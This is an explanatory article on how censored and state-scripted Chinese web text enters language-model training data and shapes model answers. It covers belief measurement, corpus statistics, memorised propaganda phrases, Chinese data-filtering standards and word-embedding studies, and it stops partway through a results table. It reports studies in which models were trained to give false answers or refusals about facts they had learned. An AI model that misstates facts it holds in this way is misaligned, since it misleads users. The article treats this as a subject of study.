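# How censored pretraining text shapes what language models believe before fine-tuning

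## Censored text, pretraining and what a model can be said to believe

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and uses them to produce text. Governments have shaped some of that writing by blocking websites, deleting posts, frightening people away from certain subjects and supplying newspapers with finished articles. Political scientists and computer scientists have begun to measure how much this control affects language models, including those that companies build outside the censoring country. Most of the evidence concerns China, which censors on a large scale and is also a major producer of language models.

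It can be hard to tell what a model believes from its answers. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 requests about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. One request concerned Liu Xiaobo, the writer and human rights defender who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. A Chinese model replied that Liu was "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology". The request, which appears in Pan and Xu's published list of prompts, had called Liu a Nobel Peace Prize winner, so the answer contradicted the question.

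At least three different histories could lie behind such an answer.

The facts may have been missing from the training text. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text available for training. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) reports that several well-known activists have no entry in China's largest online encyclopedia. A model that has learned little about a person will still produce a fluent sentence about them, often a false one.

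Alternatively, the text may have contained a false or slanted account of Liu. This fits the answer that he was a Japanese scientist poorly, since an official account of a man the state imprisoned would hardly describe him as a foreign physicist. It fits another recorded answer much better. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".

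The model may instead have learned the facts and then been trained not to state them. This does happen. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese models that usually give false answers on banned subjects occasionally give correct ones. Chatbots can also decline to answer, as three Chinese ones did when Reporters Without Borders asked about Liu's life for *Controlling information in the age of AI*.

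The answer alone does not show which history is right, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that completely wrong answers can result from content filtering as well as from sparse training data. The wording of the request is perhaps mild evidence against ignorance, because a model with no information about Liu could have repeated the description it had just received. But models of that period also contradicted their prompts for no political reason. Learning more requires examining how the model was developed.

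### The stages of training

Developers begin by collecting a corpus, a large body of text. They split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model on next-token prediction, in which the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Claims become probable when they appear often and in many settings, while a claim missing from the corpus becomes more probable only to the extent that related text supports it.

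This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, the kind that answers users. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of example requests paired with good responses. In preference training, which follows, people or other models compare responses, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracks the values models express over the course of post-training, concludes that supervised fine-tuning sets most of them and that standard preference training then changes them little.

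Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining, so a chat model is not a neutral store of knowledge with a filter added. A company can also put a filter around its product, but that filter is separate from the model's weights. When a model has learned a refusal in post-training, removing the refusal does not fully restore the original model.

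Researchers who study censored text use two other techniques. The first is continued pretraining, which means training an existing model to predict the next token on additional raw text. The ideal experiment would build the same large model several times, with and without the censored material, but few researchers can afford that. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead took a finished model that had been trained on little Chinese text and trained it further on different sets of Chinese documents. They call this an imperfect substitute.

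The other technique, word embedding, is older and takes much less computing power. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Yang and Roberts give the example of "purse", which ends up near "handbag" and far from "airplane". Embeddings cannot answer questions, but researchers can use them to check whether a corpus tends to use "democracy" in contexts more like those of "stability" or those of "chaos".

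### What "belief" means and how to measure it

In the studies that follow, a model belief is a stable tendency to treat a statement as true, or an evaluation as fitting, as measured through probabilities or answers. The term does not imply inner experience. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses it in the same way, saying that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does.

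The most direct measurement compares probabilities. Suppose a base model receives the words "Liu Xiaobo was a" and gives "writer" a probability of 0.60 and "criminal", the word a hostile official account might prefer, a probability of 0.03. The natural logarithms of these numbers are their log-probabilities, −0.51 and −3.51. Subtracting one from the other gives the log-odds:

log P(writer) − log P(criminal) = log(0.60 / 0.03) = log 20 ≈ +3.0

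Log-odds of zero mean the model gives both words the same probability. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a negative value means "criminal" is more probable. For completions longer than one token, the log-probabilities are added. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 give −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30, which is the natural logarithm of 0.10. Long statements therefore tend to score lower than short ones whatever they assert, so a fair comparison requires completions of similar length or an average per token.

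Sutradhar and Roger test whether a model separates real things from invented ones by asking whether something is real or fictional, beginning the answer with "It is", and measuring how likely the model is to continue with "real". They average over three wordings and three sets of background instructions, since one wording is rarely enough. The score is the mean for 24 real items minus the mean for 24 fictional ones, where 1 is perfect discrimination and 0 is none.

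The same arithmetic applies to a forced choice between two permitted answers. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) describe a clash between two countries, such as the shooting down of an aircraft that crossed a border, and have the model pick the country that acted more justifiably, then the one that acted less justifiably. The answer has to reverse if the model really prefers one country, but not if it merely tends to choose option A. They also swap the order of the countries and average the results. However, the log-odds can look decisive even when the model gives almost no probability to either answer. One base model in their test gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.0004, so its score means very little.

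Open answers are closer to what users see. The researcher asks an ordinary question, such as whether China is an autocracy, and a human or another model judges how favourable the reply is to the government. But a favourable reply can reflect many things besides the facts the model has learned, including its tone and its training in politeness.

The remaining approach is to ask the same question many times and check whether the answers are consistent. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites and wrote six versions of each, including a negation and a reversal. They combined these with 12 sets of instructions to make 72 prompts per statement, then sampled 30 answers to each prompt, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They scored a model's stance from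 −1 to 1, so a model that wavered between agreeing and disagreeing scored near zero.

Consistency is a limited criterion for belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so when directly asked. By that definition, a chat model that has learned to deny a massacre believes the denial, even if it would use the true account everywhere else. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead examine the model's internal representations. They count a representation as belief-like only if it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing the output.

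In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested what they call belief depth. They trained a model on invented documents stating, for example, that cakes bake at 450°F. They then checked whether the model applied the claim in related tasks such as programming a smart oven, whether it held to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its response to true statements. Plausible falsehoods often passed these tests. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A model's belief therefore comes in degrees and can depend on the task, so a single question about Liu Xiaobo would be a poor test of what a model has learned about him.

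Whether the word is useful at all is something one can test, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings (kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked for 16 different judgements or decisions on every case. They then supposed that one hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16. For a yes-or-no decision their formula is

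log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b are constants for each type of decision. If the model had no coherent belief, z inferred from some of the answers would be useless for predicting the others. For highly capable models it predicted them well, ranking between 80 and 95 per cent of comparisons correctly, where guessing would give 50. For weaker models it did much worse.

That result is a reason for some caution about the research on censorship. Much of that research uses small open models, because researchers can retrain and inspect them, but "belief" describes the behaviour of small models least well. For these models, it is safer to describe a tendency under a given test than a settled view. The result also came from three settings, none of them political.

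### Removing text and adding text

Definitions of censorship vary with the purpose. Pan and Xu, who study the output of chat models, define it as restrictions on content that a government requires and companies carry out. A broader definition is more useful for studying training text. Yang and Roberts provide most of one when they describe how governments block access, delete individual messages, add propaganda, and induce self-censorship through laws and intimidation. Self-censorship is the hardest of these to measure because the text was never written.

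The definition should also include the scripting of news. Waight and colleagues use the term state-coordinated media for news that a government has scripted or curated. In China, the ruling party's Publicity Department sends articles to newspapers, including commercial ones, and the wording then spreads to other websites. Someone assembling a corpus may collect that wording from a page with no visible link to the state.

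Omission and added propaganda can lower the log-odds by the same amount. In the example above, the log-odds of "writer" against "criminal" were +3.0. Suppose censors remove most of what people wrote about Liu's books, and the probability of "writer" falls from 0.60 to 0.06 while "criminal" stays at 0.03. The log-odds drop to +0.7. They drop to the same value if nothing is removed but newspapers print hundreds of articles calling Liu a criminal, raising the probability of that word from 0.03 to 0.30. We can distinguish the two cases only by looking at the separate log-probabilities, since omission lowers that of "writer" and propaganda raises that of "criminal". Real censorship usually does both at once, and in practice their effects are harder to separate than in this example.

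### Why the stage matters

Studies differ on the stage of training at which a chat model's political tendencies arise. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media already influences commercial models through their training data. Ceron and colleagues found that open models' stances on matters such as welfare and migration were present in most base models and persisted through post-training. Bladon and Bent, comparing base models with their chat versions, conclude that favouritism between countries originates in post-training. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things, and a view on welfare policy may arise at a different stage from a habit of siding with China in a border dispute.

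The origin of the tendency limits what can change it. If the facts about Liu never entered the corpus, no prompt will draw them out, and the model needs new text or access to a search engine. If the model learned them and post-training taught it to withhold them, the right prompt or a little further training may be enough to bring them out. The remedy is less certain for an absorbed slant, meaning a one-sided association or account learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on other examples can change the answers, but it may leave the association in place for questions the examples did not cover.

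It also affects who could change the model's behavior. Developers train refusals into a model and can reverse them, either by choice or under pressure from a government with power over them. A slant absorbed from web text may not be anyone's decision, and a company far from China can pick it up without noticing. Outsiders can seldom check directly whether a slant came from the training text, because the developers of the most widely used models do not disclose exactly what text they used.

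## How censorship changes the text collected for training

Developers gather most of their training text with crawlers, programs that visit web addresses and save the pages they find. The largest public archive of such pages, Common Crawl, has text from more than 250 billion pages. It can contain only what people have written and left open to crawlers, and developers then discard much of it. The Chinese state reduces what people write, adds text of its own, and sets rules for what Chinese developers may keep.

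### Text that nobody writes

Censorship's effect on text is well documented in encyclopedias, which researchers have long used to train language software because they are large, free and broad in subject. The two relevant Chinese ones are the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which volunteers anywhere in the world can edit, and Baidu Baike, which the search company Baidu runs in mainland China.

China blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off after its founding in 2001 and has blocked all of it since 19 May 2015, as Yang and Roberts recount. It later extended the block to every other language edition. A crawler outside China can still copy the articles, but Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that the 2015 block reduced page views by about 3 million a day. They also cite a study by Zhang and Zhu of a block in 2005, after which contributions fell even among people outside the mainland, who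 could still reach the site but had a smaller audience to write for.

By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as its blocked competitor. Yang and Roberts attribute part of that success to censorship. *Who's the Boss?*, a 2013 comparison of Chinese encyclopedias by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, gives more weight to Baidu's position as China's dominant search engine. A developer looking for Chinese reference text finds far more of it on the censored site, and Yang and Roberts note that researchers were increasingly using Baidu Baike.

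Baidu Baike's own rules affect what its entries contain. It reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names, whereas Wikipedia publishes edits at once and lets editors remain anonymous. For national leaders, political figures, political information and the military, Baidu Baike editors may cite only government outlets such as the Xinhua news agency and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This sourcing rule is easy to overlook because an entry on a party leader may still be long, even though all its sources belong to the state.

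Other topics have no entry. Yang and Roberts list the "June 4th Incident" (the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests), the Democracy Wall (where Beijing residents put up political posters in the late 1970s), and the activists Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi. When they tried to create an entry on Wu'erkaixi, the site automatically returned an error. The error is better evidence of censorship than the missing entry alone, which could mean that nobody had cared to write one.

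Citizen Lab had only missing entries as evidence of censorship, and interpreted them cautiously. It ran a script that searched Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and Hudong, another large Chinese encyclopedia, for 5,143 terms, a mixture of popular Wikipedia titles and words known to be sensitive. The script found a match for 3,600 terms in Baidu Baike and 3,539 in Hudong. The remaining 30 per cent or so had not necessarily been censored. The script missed some entries that had different titles, and Wikipedia's Chinese edition leans towards Taiwanese subjects that may have interested few people on the mainland.

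A short entry can also be a sign of censorship. Wikipedia's article on the dissident artist Ai Weiwei ran to more than 20,000 characters, compared with 3,500 in Hudong and 2,000 in Baidu Baike, even though the average Baidu article in the sample was about 55 per cent longer than the average Wikipedia one. Some entries on the Chinese sites were locked, and Hudong told users who tried to edit certain pages, "You are not allowed to edit sensitive entries". Wikipedia also locks pages, to stop vandalism, but it publishes a list of them. Citizen Lab could find no such list for either Chinese site.

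Citizen Lab warns that an article could be missing, short or locked because of officials, the company or the users. China holds websites responsible for what their users post, under vague rules, so a company may remove an article without being ordered to, and a user may decide not to write it. The cause makes no difference to a model trained on the resulting text, but it matters for estimating how much of the gap is due to the government, and for most individual entries there isn't enough evidence to determine it.

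### Text that the state supplies

Official text, by contrast, is plentiful and usually free to read. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt searched Common Crawl for 326 domains known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325. This shows that such sites get into the archive, but it doesn't measure how much text they contribute, since a domain counts the same whether it supplied one page or a million.

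In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted the pages from state and public media in FineWeb, a widely available family of corpora filtered from Common Crawl. They included every page from an outlet listed in the State Media Monitor database. These pages made up only 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages and 1.0 per cent of Russian pages. The share was far higher in some languages with little text online: 17.8 per cent in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian.

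Those figures need some care because the database includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, which account for all of the 6.8 per cent in Māori, for example. In Uyghur, outlets under state control supplied 58.5 per cent of the state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur text in the corpus. That tenth may include text from non-Chinese outlets, because the 2025 edition of the database also classes the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Radio Free Asia, as state-controlled.

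The 0.2 per cent figure for Chinese is an undercount, because counting by domain misses the large amount of official wording that other websites have copied.

In the first of their six studies, Waight and colleagues compared state-coordinated media with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. That part contains about 189 million documents. The state-coordinated media came from two collections. One held 530,694 newspaper articles, published between 2012 and 2022, that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Removing duplicates left about 622,000 articles.

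The comparison breaks each document into every sequence of five consecutive words and measures how many sequences two documents share. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, it works out as

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

Suppose a news article has 500 sequences and a web page has 1,000. The square root of 500 × 1,000 is about 707, so a similarity of 0.2 requires 142 shared sequences. A single copied passage of 146 words would be enough.

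Waight and colleagues counted two documents as a match if their similarity score was 0.2 or higher. They chose this cut-off after two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether the overlap indicated copying, either from each other or from a common source. Among the least similar matches, those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6 per cent and the other in 94.8 per cent. Some matches are therefore false, but too few to change the overall result.

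More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese corpus, contained state-coordinated wording. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3.28 and 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword, while documents mentioning football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. The political rates matter more than the average because a model learns which words tend to follow a Chinese leader's name from documents that mention that leader.

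Only 12.2 per cent of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. The domain with the most matches, a news site owned by the Party's Beijing committee, supplied 4,059 of the 3.1 million documents. The top ten also included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The list of government and news domains was incomplete, so the true proportion is probably somewhat higher. Even so, most of the wording had spread beyond official sites.

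This explains much of the gap between the two estimates. If 12.2 per cent of the matches are on recognisable sites, those matches make up 0.2 per cent of the corpus, the same share that Li and colleagues found by counting domains. The exact agreement is partly luck, because the corpora and the lists of outlets differ. Still, a developer who blocked every known state outlet would probably remove only a small part of the state's wording.

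In most of the matches behind the 1.64 per cent figure, only a passage overlaps with propaganda, and the rest of the page is something else, often a jumble of unrelated items. The figure is therefore not the share of the corpus that consists of propaganda articles. Waight and colleagues suggest two ways the wording gets in. Crawlers copy sites that are required to carry the scripts, and, probably more often, standard official phrases spread across the Chinese web without anyone directing it. A company may repeat a Party slogan on its website without having been told to, but a model trained on that page still learns the slogan.

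In another respect, the figure is too low, because the two collections cover only some of the ways the Chinese state shapes news. When Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and nearly 90,000 transcripts of state television news, they again found higher rates for politically sensitive terms. The rates for football and weather also rose, as expected, since these outlets cover sport and weather too.

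Matched documents were about 12 times as numerous as documents that overlapped with Wikipedia articles, a striking ratio for two source collections of similar size. Waight and colleagues matched the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles in the same way and found overlap in 0.13 per cent of documents. The best-known comparison, which they also report, gives a ratio of about 41 to 1. It overstates the difference because it counts only documents from the Chinese Wikipedia's domain, which made up 0.04 per cent of the corpus, and omits copies of Wikipedia text on other sites.

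### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

The corpora behind the most widely used commercial models, unlike CulturaX, are not open to inspection, so in their second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state-coordinated media in the models themselves. Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, especially text that occurred many times. The researchers cite an estimate that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, memorised only about 1 per cent of its training text, though larger models memorise more.

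The researchers therefore looked for the phrases most likely to be memorised. They used a statistical method to select 1,000 sequences of 20 words that were both common in state-coordinated media and distinctive of it, and a similar number typical of the rest of the Chinese corpus. They gave each model the first ten words and had it continue with the most probable text. They then counted how many characters had to be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the model's ending into the real one. A phrase counted as memorised if this number was less than 40 per cent of the characters in the longer ending, which allows up to seven changes when the longer ending has 20 characters.

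Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, tested in January 2025, completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state-coordinated phrases. The rate was at least as high as for ordinary web phrases, even though many of those, judging by the published examples, were legal boilerplate, which is some of the most repetitive text on the Chinese web. One example is the portal Sina's notice that publishing an article does not imply agreement with it. Waight and colleagues estimate that the state-coordinated phrases were also somewhat harder to predict, which makes lucky guessing a less likely explanation. They report that the result also holds for the newest models available when they published.

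One of the phrases that a model completed perfectly is a call to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences" and achieve the "Two Upholds" under the guidance of Xi Jinping Thought. The model must have seen this phrase or something very like it, but it could have done so on a machine manufacturer's website. Memorising the slogan is therefore not evidence that the model trained on the newspaper articles where the slogan appeared.

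To test for whole articles, the researchers took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and chose three consecutive sentences at random from each. They gave the models the first half of each passage. The five models produced 50 successful completions, covering 37 different passages. Claude Opus produced 26 of the completions and Claude Sonnet produced one.

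These passages differ in how much they prove. Several are condolence messages from Xi Jinping after an accident. These follow a fixed form, so a model that had read a few dozen could write the next one fairly accurately. Another passage reports an interest rate cut in May 2015. Given the opening, GPT-4 correctly stated that the one-year lending rate would fall by 0.25 percentage points to 5.1 per cent and the deposit rate by the same amount to 2.25 per cent. It could not have worked out those numbers from the usual wording of such announcements. The model must have encountered this one, although the numbers would also have appeared in unscripted reports.

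The memorisation tests make it very likely that commercial models trained on state-coordinated text, but they do not measure how much. Most training text leaves no trace that this method can detect, so a rate of 3 or 10 per cent for specially chosen phrases does not show what share of the corpus is state-coordinated. A model that can recite a slogan will not necessarily give answers that agree with it, so Waight and colleagues then trained a model on such text and examined its answers.

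### What publishers and regulators withhold

Publishers can also ask crawlers to stay away from their sites, and many newspapers did so as they came to see AI companies as taking their work without payment. Li and colleagues found that state-controlled outlets' share of the state media pages in FineWeb's English text rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The steepest part of the rise began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. The researchers attribute this to publishers opting out.

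The rise comes mostly from a decline in pages from independent state media. State media of all kinds shrank from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages over the same period. Multiplying these totals by the controlled share gives a rise for controlled outlets from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of English pages, and a fall for independent ones from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. This calculation uses the 2025 classification, which Li and colleagues applied to every year. Under the 2022 classification, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent, so relabelling does not explain the trend.

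China's government also regulates what developers there may train on. Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI requires a security assessment, and a technical committee known as TC260 wrote the criteria. Its first draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (October 2023), proposed blacklisting sources with more than 5 per cent illegal content, as the journalist Ben Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The draft also called on providers to use more foreign-language text. A technical document followed in March 2024. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, described it as setting a clear standard for the assessment.

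Two national standards took effect on 1 November 2025. The more general one, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), applies the 5 per cent limit twice. Before collecting from a source, a developer must check a random sample, and may not collect from that source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the developer must sample again, and may not train on the source if it exceeds the limit.

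Since a source can be a whole domain, the rule removes much more than the offending pages. If 6 of every 100 articles on a Hong Kong news site cover banned subjects, the developer must leave out the other 94 as well. The developer must also filter unlawful content out of sources under the 5 per cent limit, using keywords, classification models or manual checks.

To identify illegal and unhealthy content, the standard refers to 29 types of safety risk. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an earlier version used a list of 11 illegal and 9 undesirable types of content. The first illegal type is opposition to the basic principles of the Constitution, and the undesirable types include exaggerated headlines. A 5 per cent limit based on such a list counts political dissent and clickbait together.

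The companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), requires developers to build lists of sensitive words for text, with separate lists and classifiers for each language, and to record the web address of everything they take from a website. Anyone who trains on foreign data must include a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same batch, though the standard doesn't specify a number. "Foreign" means from outside mainland China, so it covers Taiwan and Hong Kong, where most of the uncensored writing in Chinese comes from.

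An assessor then tests the finished corpus. People read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96 per cent must be free of risky content. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 per cent must be free of risky content. A corpus of 100 million documents could therefore pass even if the classifier flagged up to 2 million of them. Even full compliance would leave some forbidden material for a model to learn, which is consistent with Casademunt and colleagues' finding that Chinese models have sometimes learned facts they usually deny.

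How far developers comply is uncertain. The "GB/T" in both standards' numbers means they are recommended, although officials use the general standard when companies register their services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated that standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, doubts that its stricter parts can be enforced in such a competitive industry. But Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, so its requirements were probably close to what large companies thought they could do.

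### Word lists, political and otherwise

Chinese developers were filtering text by keyword years before the standards. *PanGu-α* (2021), which describes an early large Chinese model, reports a hand-made list of 724 sensitive words. The developers removed any document that contained more than three of them. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) reports a list of 9,759 words, divided into "black" and "blue". Its developers deleted the whole article if it contained a black word, but only the paragraph if the word was blue.

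Much of what these lists caught was probably spam rather than political text. *ChineseWebText* (2023) illustrates its filter with a page full of links to betting sites, and the harmful subjects it names are sex, gambling, violence, discrimination, drugs and religion. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) does cite national security as a reason for filtering, but its rule removes a text only if sensitive words make up more than half the characters in at least one line. An ordinary sentence about the Tiananmen crackdown would therefore pass.

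A blocklist that contains political terms has a different effect from propaganda. Deleting every article that names a banned movement removes official denunciations as well as sympathetic accounts, so a model trained on the remaining text would tend to be ignorant of the movement rather than hostile to it.

Two other choices may matter as much as the word lists, although neither looks like censorship. The first is how to handle traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, while the mainland uses simplified ones. The PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 teams kept traditional text by converting it to simplified characters. *ChineseWebText* deleted it, which removed much of the Chinese writing that mainland censors do not control. The second is the choice of sources. *MiChao-HuaFen 1.0* (2023) describes a Chinese corpus taken mainly from news and government sites, presumably because their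 prose is clean and correct, but in China these sources are also official.

Developers elsewhere use blunt word lists too. C4, an English corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl, leaves out every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words, though no government asked for this. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that the list was first made to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene queries. It includes "porn", "sex" and various slurs. Because one listed word is enough to exclude a document, the filter removes sex education along with pornography, and people's accounts of being called slurs along with the abuse itself. By method alone, this filter is stricter than PanGu-α's. The two differ in which words are listed and who can be punished for leaving them off.

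Ordinary cleaning can also unintentionally increase the share of state text. *Bailong* (2024), which describes a model for readers of traditional Chinese, reports a filter for sex, violence and profanity. The developers discarded about 90 per cent of the Chinese text in one release of OSCAR, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, because it contained sexual content. CulturaX also draws on that release. Official prose is rarely obscene, so most of it passes such a filter. Suppose a state-coordinated phrase appears on 1 per cent of pages. If a filter removes 90 per cent of all pages but none containing the phrase, it will appear on 10 per cent of those left.

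## Word embeddings trained on censored and uncensored encyclopedias

To test whether censorship changes what software learns, Yang and Roberts ran the same training program on the censored Baidu Baike and the uncensored Chinese-language Wikipedia, then compared the results. This appears to be the first direct test. They also included the *People's Daily* as an example of text under full state control.

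Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings that Li, Zhao and colleagues had already trained and released in *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations* (2018). That paper studied analogies, such as matching provinces to their capitals. Yang and Roberts therefore had no chance to adjust the training to suit their hypothesis.

### How Word2Vec turns text into vectors

The embeddings come from an algorithm called Word2Vec. Every word starts with a random vector, here a list of 300 numbers. The program then moves through the text and pairs each word with its neighbours, up to five words away on either side. For each real pair it also draws five other words at random, as examples of words that did not occur there. It adjusts the vectors slightly to increase this quantity:

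log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · n₅)

Here w is the word's vector, c is its real neighbour's vector, and n₁ to n₅ are the random words' vectors. The dot product w · c multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the dot product into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a dot product of 0 gives 0.5 and one of 3 gives about 0.95. Over millions of adjustments, dot products rise for words that occur together and fall for words that don't.

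Two words can therefore end up with similar vectors without ever appearing side by side. If "election" and "referendum" both occur near "vote", training moves their vectors in the same direction.

A word's embedding reflects which words appear near it. "The Party ended the turmoil" and "the Party caused the turmoil" therefore have almost the same effect on the vectors for "Party" and "turmoil", even though they make different claims. A difference between two embeddings is evidence that the texts they were trained on associate words differently, but not necessarily that the texts make different claims.

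### The words and the formula

Yang and Roberts chose ten categories of words. They expected five to have less favourable associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia: freedom, democracy, elections, collective action (such as protests and petitions), and people the Party denounces. They expected the other five to have more favourable associations: social control, surveillance, the Party, historical events involving the Party, and leaders the Party praises.

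For most categories, three native speakers agreed on one representative word, such as "election". The researchers then took the 50 closest words in each encyclopedia's embedding and kept the synonyms and narrower terms. This left them less room to pick words that would give the expected answer, but it produced some odd lists. The freedom list includes "free market", "free price" and "marital autonomy". It also shares phrases such as "democracy and freedom" with the democracy list, so the two categories are not fully separate tests. For historical events and denounced people, the researchers used names.

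The researchers used two lists of attribute words to measure how favourable the associations were. The first, of propaganda words, draws on research into how the Party describes China as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining. It has 16 positive words, such as "stability" and "prosperity", and 16 negative ones, such as "turmoil" and "decline". The second, of evaluative words, comes from a general Chinese sentiment dictionary and is much broader but noisier. The published sample includes "directly take over" and "when you fall behind" as positive entries and "stray livestock" as a negative one.

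Two embeddings are not directly comparable, because each training run produces its own arbitrary axes. If one set of vectors lies far from the origin, all the angles between its words will be small, whatever the words mean. Yang and Roberts corrected for this by subtracting the mean from every axis and dividing by the standard deviation. They also kept only the words that both embeddings contained, which excluded six target words from the comparison with Baidu Baike and five from the one with the *People's Daily*. Li, Zhao and colleagues included only words that appeared at least 50 times, so a name that censors had removed almost completely would have no vector, and the shared-word rule would exclude it from the test.

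Each remaining target word gets a score:

association = mean cosine with positive words − mean cosine with negative words

The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Yang and Roberts take their formula from the word-embedding association test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. That test was inspired by the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure implicit bias in people (*The BIAS Detection Framework*, 2024). The usual version compares two groups of words within one embedding, such as male and female words (*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, 2024). Yang and Roberts instead compare the same words across two embeddings.

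An invented example with two numbers per word instead of 300 shows the calculation. Suppose that "democracy" is (3, 4) and "chaos" is (0, 5) in both embeddings, while "stability" is (4, 3) in the Wikipedia embedding and (5, 0) in the Baidu Baike embedding. Every vector has length 5, so every dot product is divided by 25.

Wikipedia: (12 + 12)/25 − (0 + 20)/25 = 0.96 − 0.80 = +0.16

Baidu Baike: (15 + 0)/25 − (0 + 20)/25 = 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20

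Now suppose the category has two more words, which score +0.10 and +0.04 in Wikipedia and +0.06 and +0.02 in Baidu Baike. The averages are +0.10 and −0.04. The effect size is the difference between them divided by the standard deviation of all six scores:

effect size = (−0.04 − 0.10) / 0.123 = −1.14

The minus sign means the words have less favourable associations in Baidu Baike. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

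A permutation test then estimates how likely such a gap is to arise by chance. It pools the six scores from both encyclopedias and splits them into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. Two of those splits give a difference at least as negative as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. An effect size of −1.14 is large, but with only three words it is weak evidence. The real categories are bigger, although the one for the Communist Party has only eight words.

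### What the embeddings showed

The table gives the effect sizes that Yang and Roberts report, with p-values in brackets. They compare both sources with Wikipedia, and a negative number means the source's associations are less favourable than Wikipedia's.

| Category | Expected sign | Baidu Baike, propaganda words | Baidu Baike, evaluative words | *People's Daily*, propaganda words | *People's Daily*, evaluative words |
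|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | − | −0.62 (0.01) | +0.06 (0.60) | −0.29 (0.11) | −0.51 (0.01) |
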